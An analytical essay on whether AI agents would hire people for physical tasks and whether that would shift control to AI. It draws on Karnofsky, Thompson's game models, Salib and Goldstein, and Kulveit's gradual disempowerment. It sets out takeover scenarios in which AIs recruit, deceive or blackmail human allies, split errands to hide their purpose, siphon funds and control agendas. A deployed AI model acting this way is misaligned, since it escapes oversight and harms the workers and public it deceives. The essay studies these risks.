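# Would AI systems rely on people to act in the physical world, and who would then be in control?

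## The claim and its steps

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, using software and making payments. Suppose an agent handles purchasing for a small firm, and a parcel for the firm is waiting at a post office. The agent can read the delivery notice, check the opening hours and write to the sender, but it cannot show an identity card at the counter, sign for the parcel or carry it away. So it posts the errand on a website, offers forty dollars and picks one of the people who answer. He sends a photograph of the parcel on the firm's doorstep, and the agent checks it and pays him.

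Agents can already hire people in this way. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that RentAHuman, a marketplace built for the purpose, opened in February 2026. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes how its software lets an agent search for people, post a task, accept an applicant, inspect proof of completion and release the payment. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reported that one task offered $40 for collecting a package in San Francisco and drew thirty applicants, but nobody had completed it two days later.

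The errand is a small case of a larger argument about catastrophic AI risk. People made the physical world for human bodies, identities and signatures. A very capable AI system with goals of its own would therefore have to work through people, and it would do better by paying them than by forcing them. The AI could then gain power over what people do without violence. Other writers start from the same dependence but conclude that people can keep AI in check as long as it needs them.

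In robotics, an agent is usually described as something that perceives, decides and acts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that deploys and evaluates AI agents, repeats this description. An actuator is the part of a system that acts on the physical world, such as a motor or gripper in a robot, or the man who goes to the counter in the parcel errand.

The agent got his help through an economic channel, meaning that it offered him something he would accept, most obviously money, but possibly goods or services. It might instead have used coercion, which means threatening to make someone worse off if they refuse, for example by publishing his private messages. Or it might have used deception, which means creating false beliefs about the task, its purpose or who is asking, for example by telling him that the box held medicine when it held something else. An agent can easily combine these methods,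 such as by paying a man in full while lying to him about the purpose of the errand.

Control is the power to choose the goal of an activity and to stop it. The man at the counter carries out the errand without controlling it. The agent does not control it either, so long as the firm's owner set the goal and can call the errand off. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. If such an AI sends for the parcel, no person chose the goal, and the people who could stop the errand may not know there is anything to stop.

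### Karnofsky on AIs without bodies

The idea was used earlier to answer sceptics who asked how software without a body could hurt anyone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took up that question in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with roughly human skills are working together to overthrow humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Each copy could do whatever a person can do from a computer.

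These systems would make money through research and trading, operate robots remotely and recruit human allies. The allies would rent servers and acquire property. Because they would officially own the property, the authorities would have trouble recognising it as an AI's base. Karnofsky compares the situation to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet and would be dangerous despite their distance.

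Wages are only a small part of this. Karnofsky's human allies of AI may receive valuable inventions or instructions for making money, but he also lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises of better treatment once AI is in charge. These allies matter most at the start, before the AI's base can build robots and weapons for itself. If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a web supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly lists paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. It compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

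Unlike either text, the economic argument depends on AI preferring to pay people. It also needs robots to lag behind people for a while, which makes it the more demanding argument. The writer Gregory Stock comes closer to it in Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, where he suggests that a superintelligent AI would have no need to enslave people or get rid of them, because they are so useful.

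### The six premises

Written out, the economic argument runs as follows.

1. People designed doors, tools, vehicles, identity checks and signatures on the assumption that a human would use them.
2. AI systems can plan, communicate and pay, but they have few bodies.
3. Robots that match people at physical work will stay scarce or costly for some time.
4. Paying people is cheaper and less risky for an AI than forcing them.
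5. An AI that needs physical work therefore has reason to keep people alive, willing and paid.
6. Whoever sets the tasks and pays for them directs the work.

Premises 1 to 3 are meant to establish that AI needs people. Premise 4 is about how it would get their help, and premise 5 follows only if all four hold. Premise 6 is about control, and it would be just as true or false of a human employer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. For example, a completed parcel errand is decent evidence that an agent could not do the errand itself and could pay someone who could, but it is not evidence about whether threats would have cost less.

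Premise 1 covers both physical tasks, such as opening a locked door, and contracts, which need a party that a court can hold to them. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the other party to its agreement with the man at the counter has to be the developer, the company that owns the account or the marketplace. The premise would weaken wherever businesses and courts stopped asking for a person. A parcel locker that opens with a code removes the identity check, though somebody still has to carry the box. Karnofsky notes that renting a server doesn't require appearing in person, and that an AI system could sign an agreement digitally and wire the money itself. Even company law may be a weak barrier. The JURIST article cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who argued in 1986 that nothing in corporate law would prevent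 a company from replacing its workers with machines, handing its decisions to computers and buying back its own stock.

AI's lack of bodies is a matter of degree. *Physical AI* (2026) places AI systems on a scale according to how closely they connect with the physical world. At the loose end, AI helps with design and decisions, and people carry everything out. At the tight end, it runs single robots, then groups of them, and eventually equipment throughout factories, power grids and cities. Premise 2 would be hard to defend if AI systems worked at the tight end across many trades with no person finishing the job. Zhu and Cai reviewed evidence up to the end of August 2026 and found that robots and automated laboratories had shown what they could do within set bounds, but had not yet shown that they could run reliably unattended in open settings. However, an AI with money may be able to act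 through many people even if it owns no robots. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects.

The price of a durable robot is the figure to watch for premise 3. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* imagines one that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Running around the clock, it would save about $5,000 a week in wages and pay for itself in six weeks. Premise 3 would fail if firms could buy such robots in large numbers and the robots did the whole job.

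The calculation leaves out repairs. In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, argues that a robot is not worth having if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). He also thinks that robot hands fall well short of human ones. Cotra suspects that software is the larger problem. If she is right, existing robots could become useful rather suddenly. Whoever is right, the premise would no longer hold once there is what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain and copy themselves if every human died.

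The reasoning behind premise 4 is familiar from ordinary employment. A threatened worker has reason to go to the police or do the job badly, so somebody has to watch him, whereas a paid worker has reason to come back. Economists have modeled this choice. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes an acquisitive AI that refrains from taking everything under fairly weak conditions. An AI system that got the same work out of people by threats, for less money and with little risk of discovery, would be evidence against the premise.

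Deception is a harder case for the argument, because premise 4 compares only payment and force. A lie may cost nothing, and a worker who does not know what he is helping with can hardly be called willing. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that legal rights would give AI systems less reason to deceive, because they could pursue their goals openly and bargain for what they wanted. Without such rights, an AI that expects people to shut it down if they discover it would find it difficult to advertise for help under its own name.

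Premise 5 gives an AI a reason to keep people alive and paid only if it needs their work, and only for as long as it does. In their debate, Cotra asks about AI systems that depend on the unskilled labour of a thousand people. Lee replies that it would take tens of millions, but even that is a small fraction of humanity.

Needing people also doesn't guarantee treating them well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while still relying on human beings. They add that societies eventually collapse if they fail to support basic human needs. This limits how badly a dependent ruler can behave, but the limit is weak and can take a long time to matter. If an AI-run business depended on its workers and still cheated them, or wore them out and replaced them, that would count against premise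 5 but not against the premises about bodies and robots.

Premise 6 infers who directs the work from who pays for it, but in many ordinary cases these are different people. A patient requests and pays for an operation, yet the surgeon decides where to cut and may decline to operate. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that delegation alone does not disempower people, since they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The premise would fail if people paid by an AI regularly refused or halted tasks and those decisions stood. JURIST, following Dan-Cohen, advises looking at who actually has control rather than who has it formally. In the parcel errand, for example, the listing may name the agent as the one hiring, while the firm's owner holds the bank account.

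### Two readings of the reversal

When an AI system hires a person, it reverses the usual arrangement in which people set tasks for machines. Writers disagree about who is then in control.

On one reading, people still perform the actions, but the AI decides what the actions are for. Umang Bhatt, who works on trustworthy AI at Cambridge, calls people in this position a "Human API", after the interfaces that programs use to call on each other (Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*). He writes that a clinician who signs off on a treatment plan exercises authority, but one whom the software merely prompts to check for a fever is functioning as a thermometer.

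In a nastier example from JURIST, someone tells an agent to find out all it can about a person's daily routine. The agent hires one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside. Each errand looks harmless, and the workers can't object to a purpose they don't know about. A human chose the goal in this example, but a misaligned AI could split up its own goal in the same way. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

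On the other reading, an AI's need for people gives people power over it. Lee argued this in 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. If an AI designed a virus that killed everyone, its data centres would soon stop, because large staffs keep the power and the networks running, and Lee saw few if any robots that could mend an underground cable or replace a failing server. An AI would also need people to help it build new weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but building one took tens of thousands of people, and President Truman decided how to use it. Lee doubts that an AI could inspire the loyalty that months or years of secret work would require. He advises keeping people firmly in charge of power plants, factories and weapons.

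Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have a similar hold over economies and states. In their account, these institutions have served people fairly well because they could not run without human labour and participation. They worry that people would lose this hold if AI made their participation unnecessary.

Both readings could be true at once, with control divided. An AI might choose the goals of the work while the people doing it kept the power to stop it. Much would depend on whether people could refuse together. When Cotra raised the possibility of workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI directs them, Lee said he did not think people would put up with it, and he hoped they wouldn't. He was talking about a whole society. One person's refusal would matter much less, because an agent with thirty applicants for a $40 parcel job could ask the other twenty-nine.

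## Economic models of whether an AI would buy human labour or take it

Premise 4 is that paying people would cost an AI less than forcing them. Economists have studied the same incentives in kings, bandits and tax collectors. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies their reasoning to a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and for this it needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. Thompson intends the same reasoning to apply if the AI wants human labour or political power.

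### Theft, trade and punishment

In the basic game, the AI moves first and either trades for the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people either do nothing or go to the trouble of taking the zinc back and punishing the AI, for example by fining it or capping its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, second best if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. People do best if the AI trades. If it steals, they lose something whether or not they respond, and either loss may be the larger.

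Thompson solves the game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. In an example with invented numbers, the AI gets 10 from unpunished theft, 6 from trade and −5 from punished theft. People lose 8 if they ignore a theft and 3 if they punish it, so they would punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it trades for 6 rather than stealing for −5. If people would instead lose 12 by punishing a theft, they would ignore it and lose 8, so the AI could steal safely.

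A harsher penalty would make no difference in the second case, because people still wouldn't impose it. Small thefts are therefore hard to deter. A worker whom an AI agent cheats out of $40 for a parcel errand is unlikely to go to court, so the threat of a penalty won't deter the agent unless a marketplace or regulator acts for many such workers. Thompson accepts that people might put up with some harm from AI, as they do with some crime, because preventing all of it would cost too much.

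### When nobody can punish the AI

The AI in the basic game pays only because a government can make theft worse for it than paying. Thompson then considers an AI too strong for any government to restrain, but surrounded by equally strong rivals that each control their own area. People can move to a rival that takes less. The game repeats forever, and people leave for good if their local AI ever takes everything. The AI therefore has a reason to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay.

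Call the AI's gain from taking everything A, its gain in each period from skimming B, and the smaller amount that it can still take in each period after people have left C. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on one unit that arrives a period later. The AI skims if

δ × (A − C) ≥ A − B.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by taking everything instead of only a part. The left-hand side is how much less it takes later, weighted by its patience.

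If the AI has no rivals, people have nowhere else to go. But the AI still loses when its subjects produce less, because it takes a share of what they make. The economist Mancur Olson called this an encompassing interest. The same inequality applies, with a tax in place of skimming and C now standing for what the AI can take from people who have lost their reason to work. Thompson adds that such an AI might limit its own powers, for example by fixing a tax rate or capping its share, because people who feel secure produce more.

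In the last extension, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in the future. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, stealing is barely worthwhile, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. If prompt delivery is worth 6 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 4, it will pay in advance when it values later delivery at least two thirds as much as prompt delivery. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

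| Situation | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to punish theft | Buys | Buys |
| People can flee to rival AIs | Skims | Takes everything once, and people leave |
| One AI rules and people cannot leave | Taxes | Takes everything, then whatever people still make |
| The AI has one chance, and people withhold output | Pays in advance | Leaves people at subsistence |

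Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have no exit option, and the AI is short-sighted. This is more hopeful than most writing on the subject, but it gives premise 4 only limited support. In the two middle rows of the table, the AI never buys anything because, under the model's assumptions, what it can still take after people flee or stop working is worth more to it than trade. People stay alive and productive but are not paid. Thompson himself says that slavery fits the case of the lone ruler. A patient owner would provide food, health care and schooling where these raised output.

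People do get paid in the last row, but two features of that game help them. They act as a single player, so no individual defects by producing a surplus. The AI can also steal, trade or walk away, but it cannot make threats, such as cutting off the water until people produce more zinc. Because the model leaves out threats, it can't show that payment serves the AI better than coercion. Judging how well forced labour has worked in practice requires historical evidence.

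### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI can either seize everything people have, which yields 100 once and nothing afterwards, or take a share worth 20 in every period, starting now. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the next period's 20 is worth 18 today and the one after that 16.2. If the stream never ends, it is worth 20 ÷ (1 − δ) in total, or 200 when δ is 0.9. The AI is patient enough to gain more from the share than from seizing everything whenever δ exceeds 0.8.

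Now suppose robots replace people after T periods, and the AI's income from people then stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth 200 × (1 − 0.9^T), which is 93.7 if T is 6 and 104.3 if T is 7. Sharing is therefore better for the AI only if people stay useful for at least seven periods.

More patience would hardly help. An AI that valued the future as much as the present would still need six periods, because five shares of 20 only equal what it could seize at once. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Such patience protects people in a game that never ends, but much less if they are about to become replaceable.

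An AI's patience also depends on its security. If an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and believes there is a one-in-five chance each period that people will find and delete it, it should value the next period's income at only about 0.79 of its face value. If seizing everything now would remove that danger, the AI would do better to seize it than to accept even an endless stream of income.

The example also assumes that the AI must seize everything now or lose the chance. If it can wait, it gets 20 today and can still take 100 one period later, which is worth 90 today, for a total of 110. It keeps gaining by waiting as long as people keep producing, but has no reason to wait once the robots arrive. On these assumptions, people are safe while the AI needs them, but they can't infer from its sharing during that time what will happen afterwards.

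### Comparative advantage and its limits

All of this assumes that a superintelligent AI would want something people make. Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* credits David Ricardo with first formalising the idea in 1817, and illustrates it with a master who is better than his apprentice at every task. The apprentice should still wind the bobbins, because his time is worth less than the master's in other uses.

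The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates comparative advantage with a numerical example. Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so hiring Betty saves her $200, even though Alice is faster.

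They then imagine an AI that cares only about discovering prime numbers and is better than any technician at maintaining servers. Steering a repair robot would take computing power away from the search for primes, so the AI might instead hire a technician and offer in return something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

However, an AI, unlike Alice, can run another copy of itself when it needs more hours. Suppose Alice could rent a copy of herself for $20 an hour. The copy would finish the tax return for $10, so Betty could charge no more than that for an hour's work. If she charged $9, both women would still gain from the trade, provided Betty had no better offer. But she couldn't live on $9 an hour if food and rent cost her $15 for every hour she worked.

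Robots would set a similar ceiling on wages for physical work. The $30,000 robot imagined in AI Frontiers would cost about $3.40 an hour if it ran around the clock for a year, before power and repairs. An employer who could buy such robots freely would not pay a person much more than that to do the same job.

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people with horses, which still do some work in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. Defenders of comparative advantage don't really dispute this. In the discussion around *Why I’m worried about job loss*, one of them argues that people will always have some productive task to do, but grants that wages could be arbitrarily low if AIs and people are substitutes.

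*AGI will not make labor worthless* makes a more optimistic case on other grounds. It argues that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but that AIs are not perfect substitutes for people, who, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to become more productive. It adds that people will own the AIs and spend the gains on things that other people make. The essay concedes that this is not a mathematical deduction, and that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough pay to feed themselves. The point about ownership is a good one if people control their AI systems. If a misaligned AI kept its earnings for itself, no human owner would have those gains to spend.

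### Ants and sunlight

Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do plenty of work people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing off other insects or carrying glue into cracks. She is responding to the common argument that a superintelligent AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day. A colony could also clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria if it worked as fast as one kind of ant strips a carcass. This might cost $5 a day, whereas human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

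People don't hire ants, because we can't explain the job to them or promise them sugar as payment, and an ant may not be able to remember a bargain for five minutes. An AI wouldn't have these problems with people, who can understand an offer, agree to it and keep their word. Grace also doubts that people would need to understand an AI's more advanced ideas to trade with it, since most useful bargains are simple.

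Grace's argument is a good answer to the claim that trade between very unequal parties is impossible, but it is weaker support for the claim that an AI would prefer to pay. One of the simplest bargains Grace imagines is telling the ants to leave if they don't want to be killed. Both sides might be better off than if the householder used poison, but the offer is a threat, and the ants earn nothing by accepting it. Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee fair terms either. People can give a dog instructions and reward it while still owning it, and slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved.

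The comparison with ants also overstates people's usefulness, because ants can fit into places that people can't reach, while AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. Grace accepts that people will at some point be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, but doubts that this must happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful. If it happens much later, people may remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

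In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the claim that a superintelligent AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who wants it. He also wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit, even if he wanted one, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

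Yudkowsky accepts that comparative advantage is real. In his example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than another, and trade cuts the faster country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the slower country's from 50 to 45. But this arithmetic holds only if both countries and their workers go on existing. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other country's land. European settlers could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth more to them than the labour of the people who lived on it. For a superintelligent AI, the question would be whether people could make more with the sunlight that reaches the Earth than the AI could.

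This objection seriously weakens the case for trade, though the version about sunlight concerns a late stage. An AI that can build a shell around the Sun presumably no longer needs people to do physical tasks for it. That version also assumes that some AI would keep wanting more energy without limit. Yudkowsky expects this because more tenacious systems are more profitable, so companies will keep building them. The version about land requires much weaker assumptions. It could apply as soon as people's farms, power stations and water were worth more to an AI than the work people did for it.

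### Bargaining instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, has made perhaps the fullest case that misaligned AIs would trade. He argues that if AI systems could own property and sell their work, they could buy what they wanted, and very capable ones would earn more. A plan to seize power might fail, and each additional ally would make discovery more likely. War also destroys things that both sides could have used. AI systems might even want to protect the property of weaker and older parties, since newer models would eventually make them obsolete too.

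Barnett thinks humans and AIs are much more likely to negotiate a settlement than to fight, because both sides can usually do better by settling. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent, assuming that transformative AI arrives this century.

People's share of such a settlement would depend on each side's chance of winning a war and on how much the war would destroy. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between people and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and either side would be equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would accept any division that gave them more than that. If the AIs instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning, people could expect only 4 per cent from a war and the AIs 76 per cent, so a settlement would leave people with between 4 and 24 per cent.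 If the AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, people could get at most 2 per cent.

So Barnett may be right that both sides would settle, but the terms could still be dreadful for people, and the settlement might not last. If an AI keeps growing stronger, it has less to lose from war every year, and it can come back and demand new terms. Rational parties sometimes fight because they cannot trust each other's promises. Barnett sees little reason to expect this or the other usual causes of war, which is hard to accept when one party's strength is changing so fast.

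### Contracts and property for AI

Salib and Goldstein also want peace through trade, but they think the law would have to change first. Today a company owns its AI systems and can delete or retrain them. A misaligned AI would therefore expect people to shut it down whatever it did, and the threat of further punishment would not deter it. Thompson's basic game has the same problem, because punishment works there when the AI can earn something by trading honestly, and an AI that can't keep its earnings gains nothing from honest trade.

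They model the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Giving AIs only a right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. If people exploit the AIs but treat them a little better than before, the AIs must get a payoff of more than 1,000, or they would rather attack. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone, and AIs that are left alone do best by attacking. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because every concession lowers their own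 payoff.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to bring the case, but courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine or an hour of computing time. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to either side, while an attack is worth at most 5,000 and ends the trading for good. Trade is therefore worth more than an attack if it lasts at least 1,667 exchanges, which are worth 5,001 in total.

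That total gives future exchanges the same weight as present ones. If the AI discounts future exchanges, even an endless series of them may not be enough, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed. With a discount factor of 0.9 per exchange, an endless series of 3s is worth only 30. The total can pass 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994. That is less demanding than it looks, because exchanges could follow each other quickly. At a thousand exchanges a year, a factor of 0.9994 per exchange means that the AI values next year's income at only 55 per cent of this year's. The outcome depends on how much trade brings in each year compared with what an attack would seize, as in the illustration with 20 and 100.

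Fear of attack can also prevent trade. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. A side that thinks there is a 50% chance of attack would expect 3,000 on average from attacking. It would prefer to trade only if trade were worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein recognise that both peace and war can be stable in their game, and they see legal rights partly as a signal that people intend to keep the peace.

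A known end date would be even more dangerous than an uncertain one. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. In a known last round, each side would gain far more by attacking than by trading once more. Expecting that attack, each would want to strike one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Both sides would be in nearly this position if they knew when robots would replace people.

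They also cite studies of trade between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but in neither case was one side about to get machines that could replace the other.

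### If human work loses its value

Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal would fail in the long run if human labour lost its value to AIs. People could still sell land, metals or computers, but only until they had sold what the AIs wanted. After that, peace would depend on the value of human labour, which would depend on which resource AIs were short of.

If AIs were short of computing power, hiring people would make sense, because people don't need AI chips to live. If AIs were short of energy, they would compete with people for it. An AI that could do the same work as people with less energy would have reason to take over the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a more powerful AI would solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion reactors, and go back to being short of chips. But an AI that could build fusion reactors could probably build chip factories,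 which also need power, land and materials.

They suggest that the law could forbid AIs from getting better at tasks where people still have an advantage. This would help keep human work valuable. But people would have to enforce the rule against the systems that would gain most by breaking it, and forgo cheaper goods while it was in force.

Thompson's basic game doesn't depend on human labour being worth anything. The AI pays for zinc because people own it and can punish theft. His three extensions do depend on labour, because in them the AI holds back, or pays in advance, only for the sake of what people will produce later. An AI that could mine its own zinc would have no reason to do either. Thompson suggests that people who had something a self-sufficient AI wanted could still pay it to stop harming them, for example by polluting.

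Barnett's argument can hold even if human labour is worthless, as long as an AI would still lose a lot by fighting people. People would then have to rely on their power to punish the AI or make war damaging to it, and they could bargain for no more than what it would lose by defeating them. That power may come from work, as with the data-centre staff in Lee's argument, and people would then lose it when robots took over their jobs.

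## How paying for labour could move control from people to AI

Employers depend on their workers and still tell them what to do. Similarly, an AI that hired people might need them for every physical task and still choose every goal, unless enough of them were able and willing to stop work at the same time. This would be enough to satisfy premise 6, that whoever sets the tasks and pays for them directs the work.

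### Four ways control could move

Four features of paid work could mean that few workers refuse. Human employers have relied on all four, and people have found remedies, but most of these depend on courts or picketing workers being able to put pressure on the employer. The argument that AI systems would rely on the same features is so far based more on reasoning about incentives than on observation.

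An employer can divide a job until nobody doing it can tell what it is for. In the JURIST example, three workers together tracked a stranger's movements, but each saw only one harmless errand. A human plotter usually has to tell a few managers the plan, but an AI that writes all the instructions does not. Workers don't have to be loyal to a plan they know nothing about, which weakens Lee's argument that an AI could not inspire the loyalty that secret work requires.

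An obvious way to counter this is to require anyone hiring a worker to disclose who they are and whom they are acting for. A worker who knew that an agent was acting for a particular company could look the company up, and the risk of criminal liability would give them a reason to. A marketplace or regulator that saw all the postings could also connect errands that no single worker could. However, the client's name doesn't reveal the purpose of the work, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to lie about that purpose, so somebody would have to check it.

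The second feature is competition between workers. If thirty people apply for a parcel errand, one person's refusal changes little and costs him $40. Unions and strikes exist to solve this problem. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes and boycotts among the ways people deliberately steer an economy, and they expect unions to lose leverage once AI can do their members' jobs. Where robots can't do the physical work, only other people can replace the strikers, so a strike could still be effective. But it would be hard to organise if an AI agent hired each worker separately through a website and the workers didn't know who the others were.

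People may also come to depend on income from AI. Someone who earns a twentieth of his living from an AI can turn down a job that worries him, but someone who earns nine tenths of it that way has to consider whether he could still pay the rent. The AI needn't threaten him, because it can stop offering him work, and for someone with no other way to earn a living, losing an offer is little different from being punished. Law can reduce this dependence through unemployment pay, notice periods and rules that stop one buyer from taking over a whole labour market. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that public support creates a dependence of its own. If the state hands out the wealth that AI produces, it gains power over people and they lose power over it.

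Finally, the AI may gain money and information from each transaction. Suppose an agent charges customers $50 for an errand and pays the worker $40. After four errands, it has enough to pay for a fifth that no customer ordered. It also learns which workers finish on time, which accept low pay and which ask awkward questions, and it can stop hiring those who ask them. This information would make it easier for the agent to hide the purpose of the work and to replace anyone who objected.

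People can keep some control by owning the AI and its bank account. The money then belongs to the owner, who can read the statements, cap the spending or close the account. But an owner who is making money may not check closely. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and they suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

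### How many people would have to refuse

A simple calculation shows when refusal would work. Suppose a task needs n workers, and L people are able to do it. The work can go ahead as long as at least n of them are willing, so refusal blocks it only if more than L − n people refuse. As a share of the pool, that is more than

1 − n/L.

The needs in the following table are invented examples, except for the parcel errand. The second row uses a world labour force of about 3.6 billion.

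| Task | Workers needed (n) | Pool (L) | Share that must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting one parcel | 1 | 30 | All thirty |
| General physical work | 10 million | 3.6 billion | More than 99.7% |
| Specialist work | 40,000 | 50,000 | More than 20% |
| The same, after 10,000 more people train | 40,000 | 60,000 | More than 33% |
| The same, after machines take over half the work | 20,000 | 50,000 | More than 60% |

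People's leverage over an AI lies mainly in scarce skills. Over 3.59 billion people would have to refuse in order to block the general work, far more than any movement in history has involved. For the specialist work, 10,001 would be enough, and a professional association could plausibly organise that many. The number of workers an AI would need is disputed, but even if it needed 100 million for the general work, more than 97% of the labour force would have to refuse to block it.

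The calculation understates the leverage of general workers in one respect. An AI can't draw on the whole world for a job in one place, so ordinary workers who live nearby can have as much leverage as specialists. If a power station needs 300 people and only 400 live within reach of it, 101 refusals would stop the work, at least until others moved there.

It is too optimistic about specialists, because it assumes that those who refuse will keep refusing. Suppose the AI needs 40,000 of the 50,000 specialists and 12,000 walk out. It is then 2,000 short, so it has to win back only one striker in six. A bonus of $50,000 for each of those 2,000 would cost $100 million, which may be little to an AI that can do most of the world's office work. If it had to pay the same bonus to all 40,000, the bill would be $2 billion. The specialists would gain a lot of money from the strike, but the work would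 still go ahead. Scarcity reliably gives people power over their pay, but it gives them power over the goal only if enough of them know what the goal is and would refuse to work towards it however much they were offered.

Delay would also make a strike by the specialists less likely to work. An AI that foresaw a strike could train more specialists or automate part of the work, and the last two rows of the table show how quickly either would raise the number of refusals needed. Refusing would probably work best early, when the specialists had the least reason to think anything was wrong.

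### Measuring who decides

People can block a task by refusing to do it, but choosing its purpose takes a different kind of power. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, proposes a way to measure that power. It starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

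In a five-member committee that decides by majority, for example, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. At first, all ten consist of people. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one coalition is still entirely human, but every coalition includes at least one person. If AI systems take a third seat, no coalition is entirely human, and the three AIs can settle every question without a person's vote, even though this change replaced only one member, as each earlier change did.

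Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Size alone would not be enough, because in the committee the minimal decisive coalitions have three members throughout, while their membership changes completely.

They describe three ways people could lose collective agency. People may drop out of the decision, AI systems may join it, or an AI may control the agenda by choosing which options people see. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of these, because people would not know about the options the AI had left out. People might hold all five seats on the committee and vote freely between two plans that both suited the AI. Hired workers would be in a similar position if they could choose among errands but never saw what else the money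 could have paid for.

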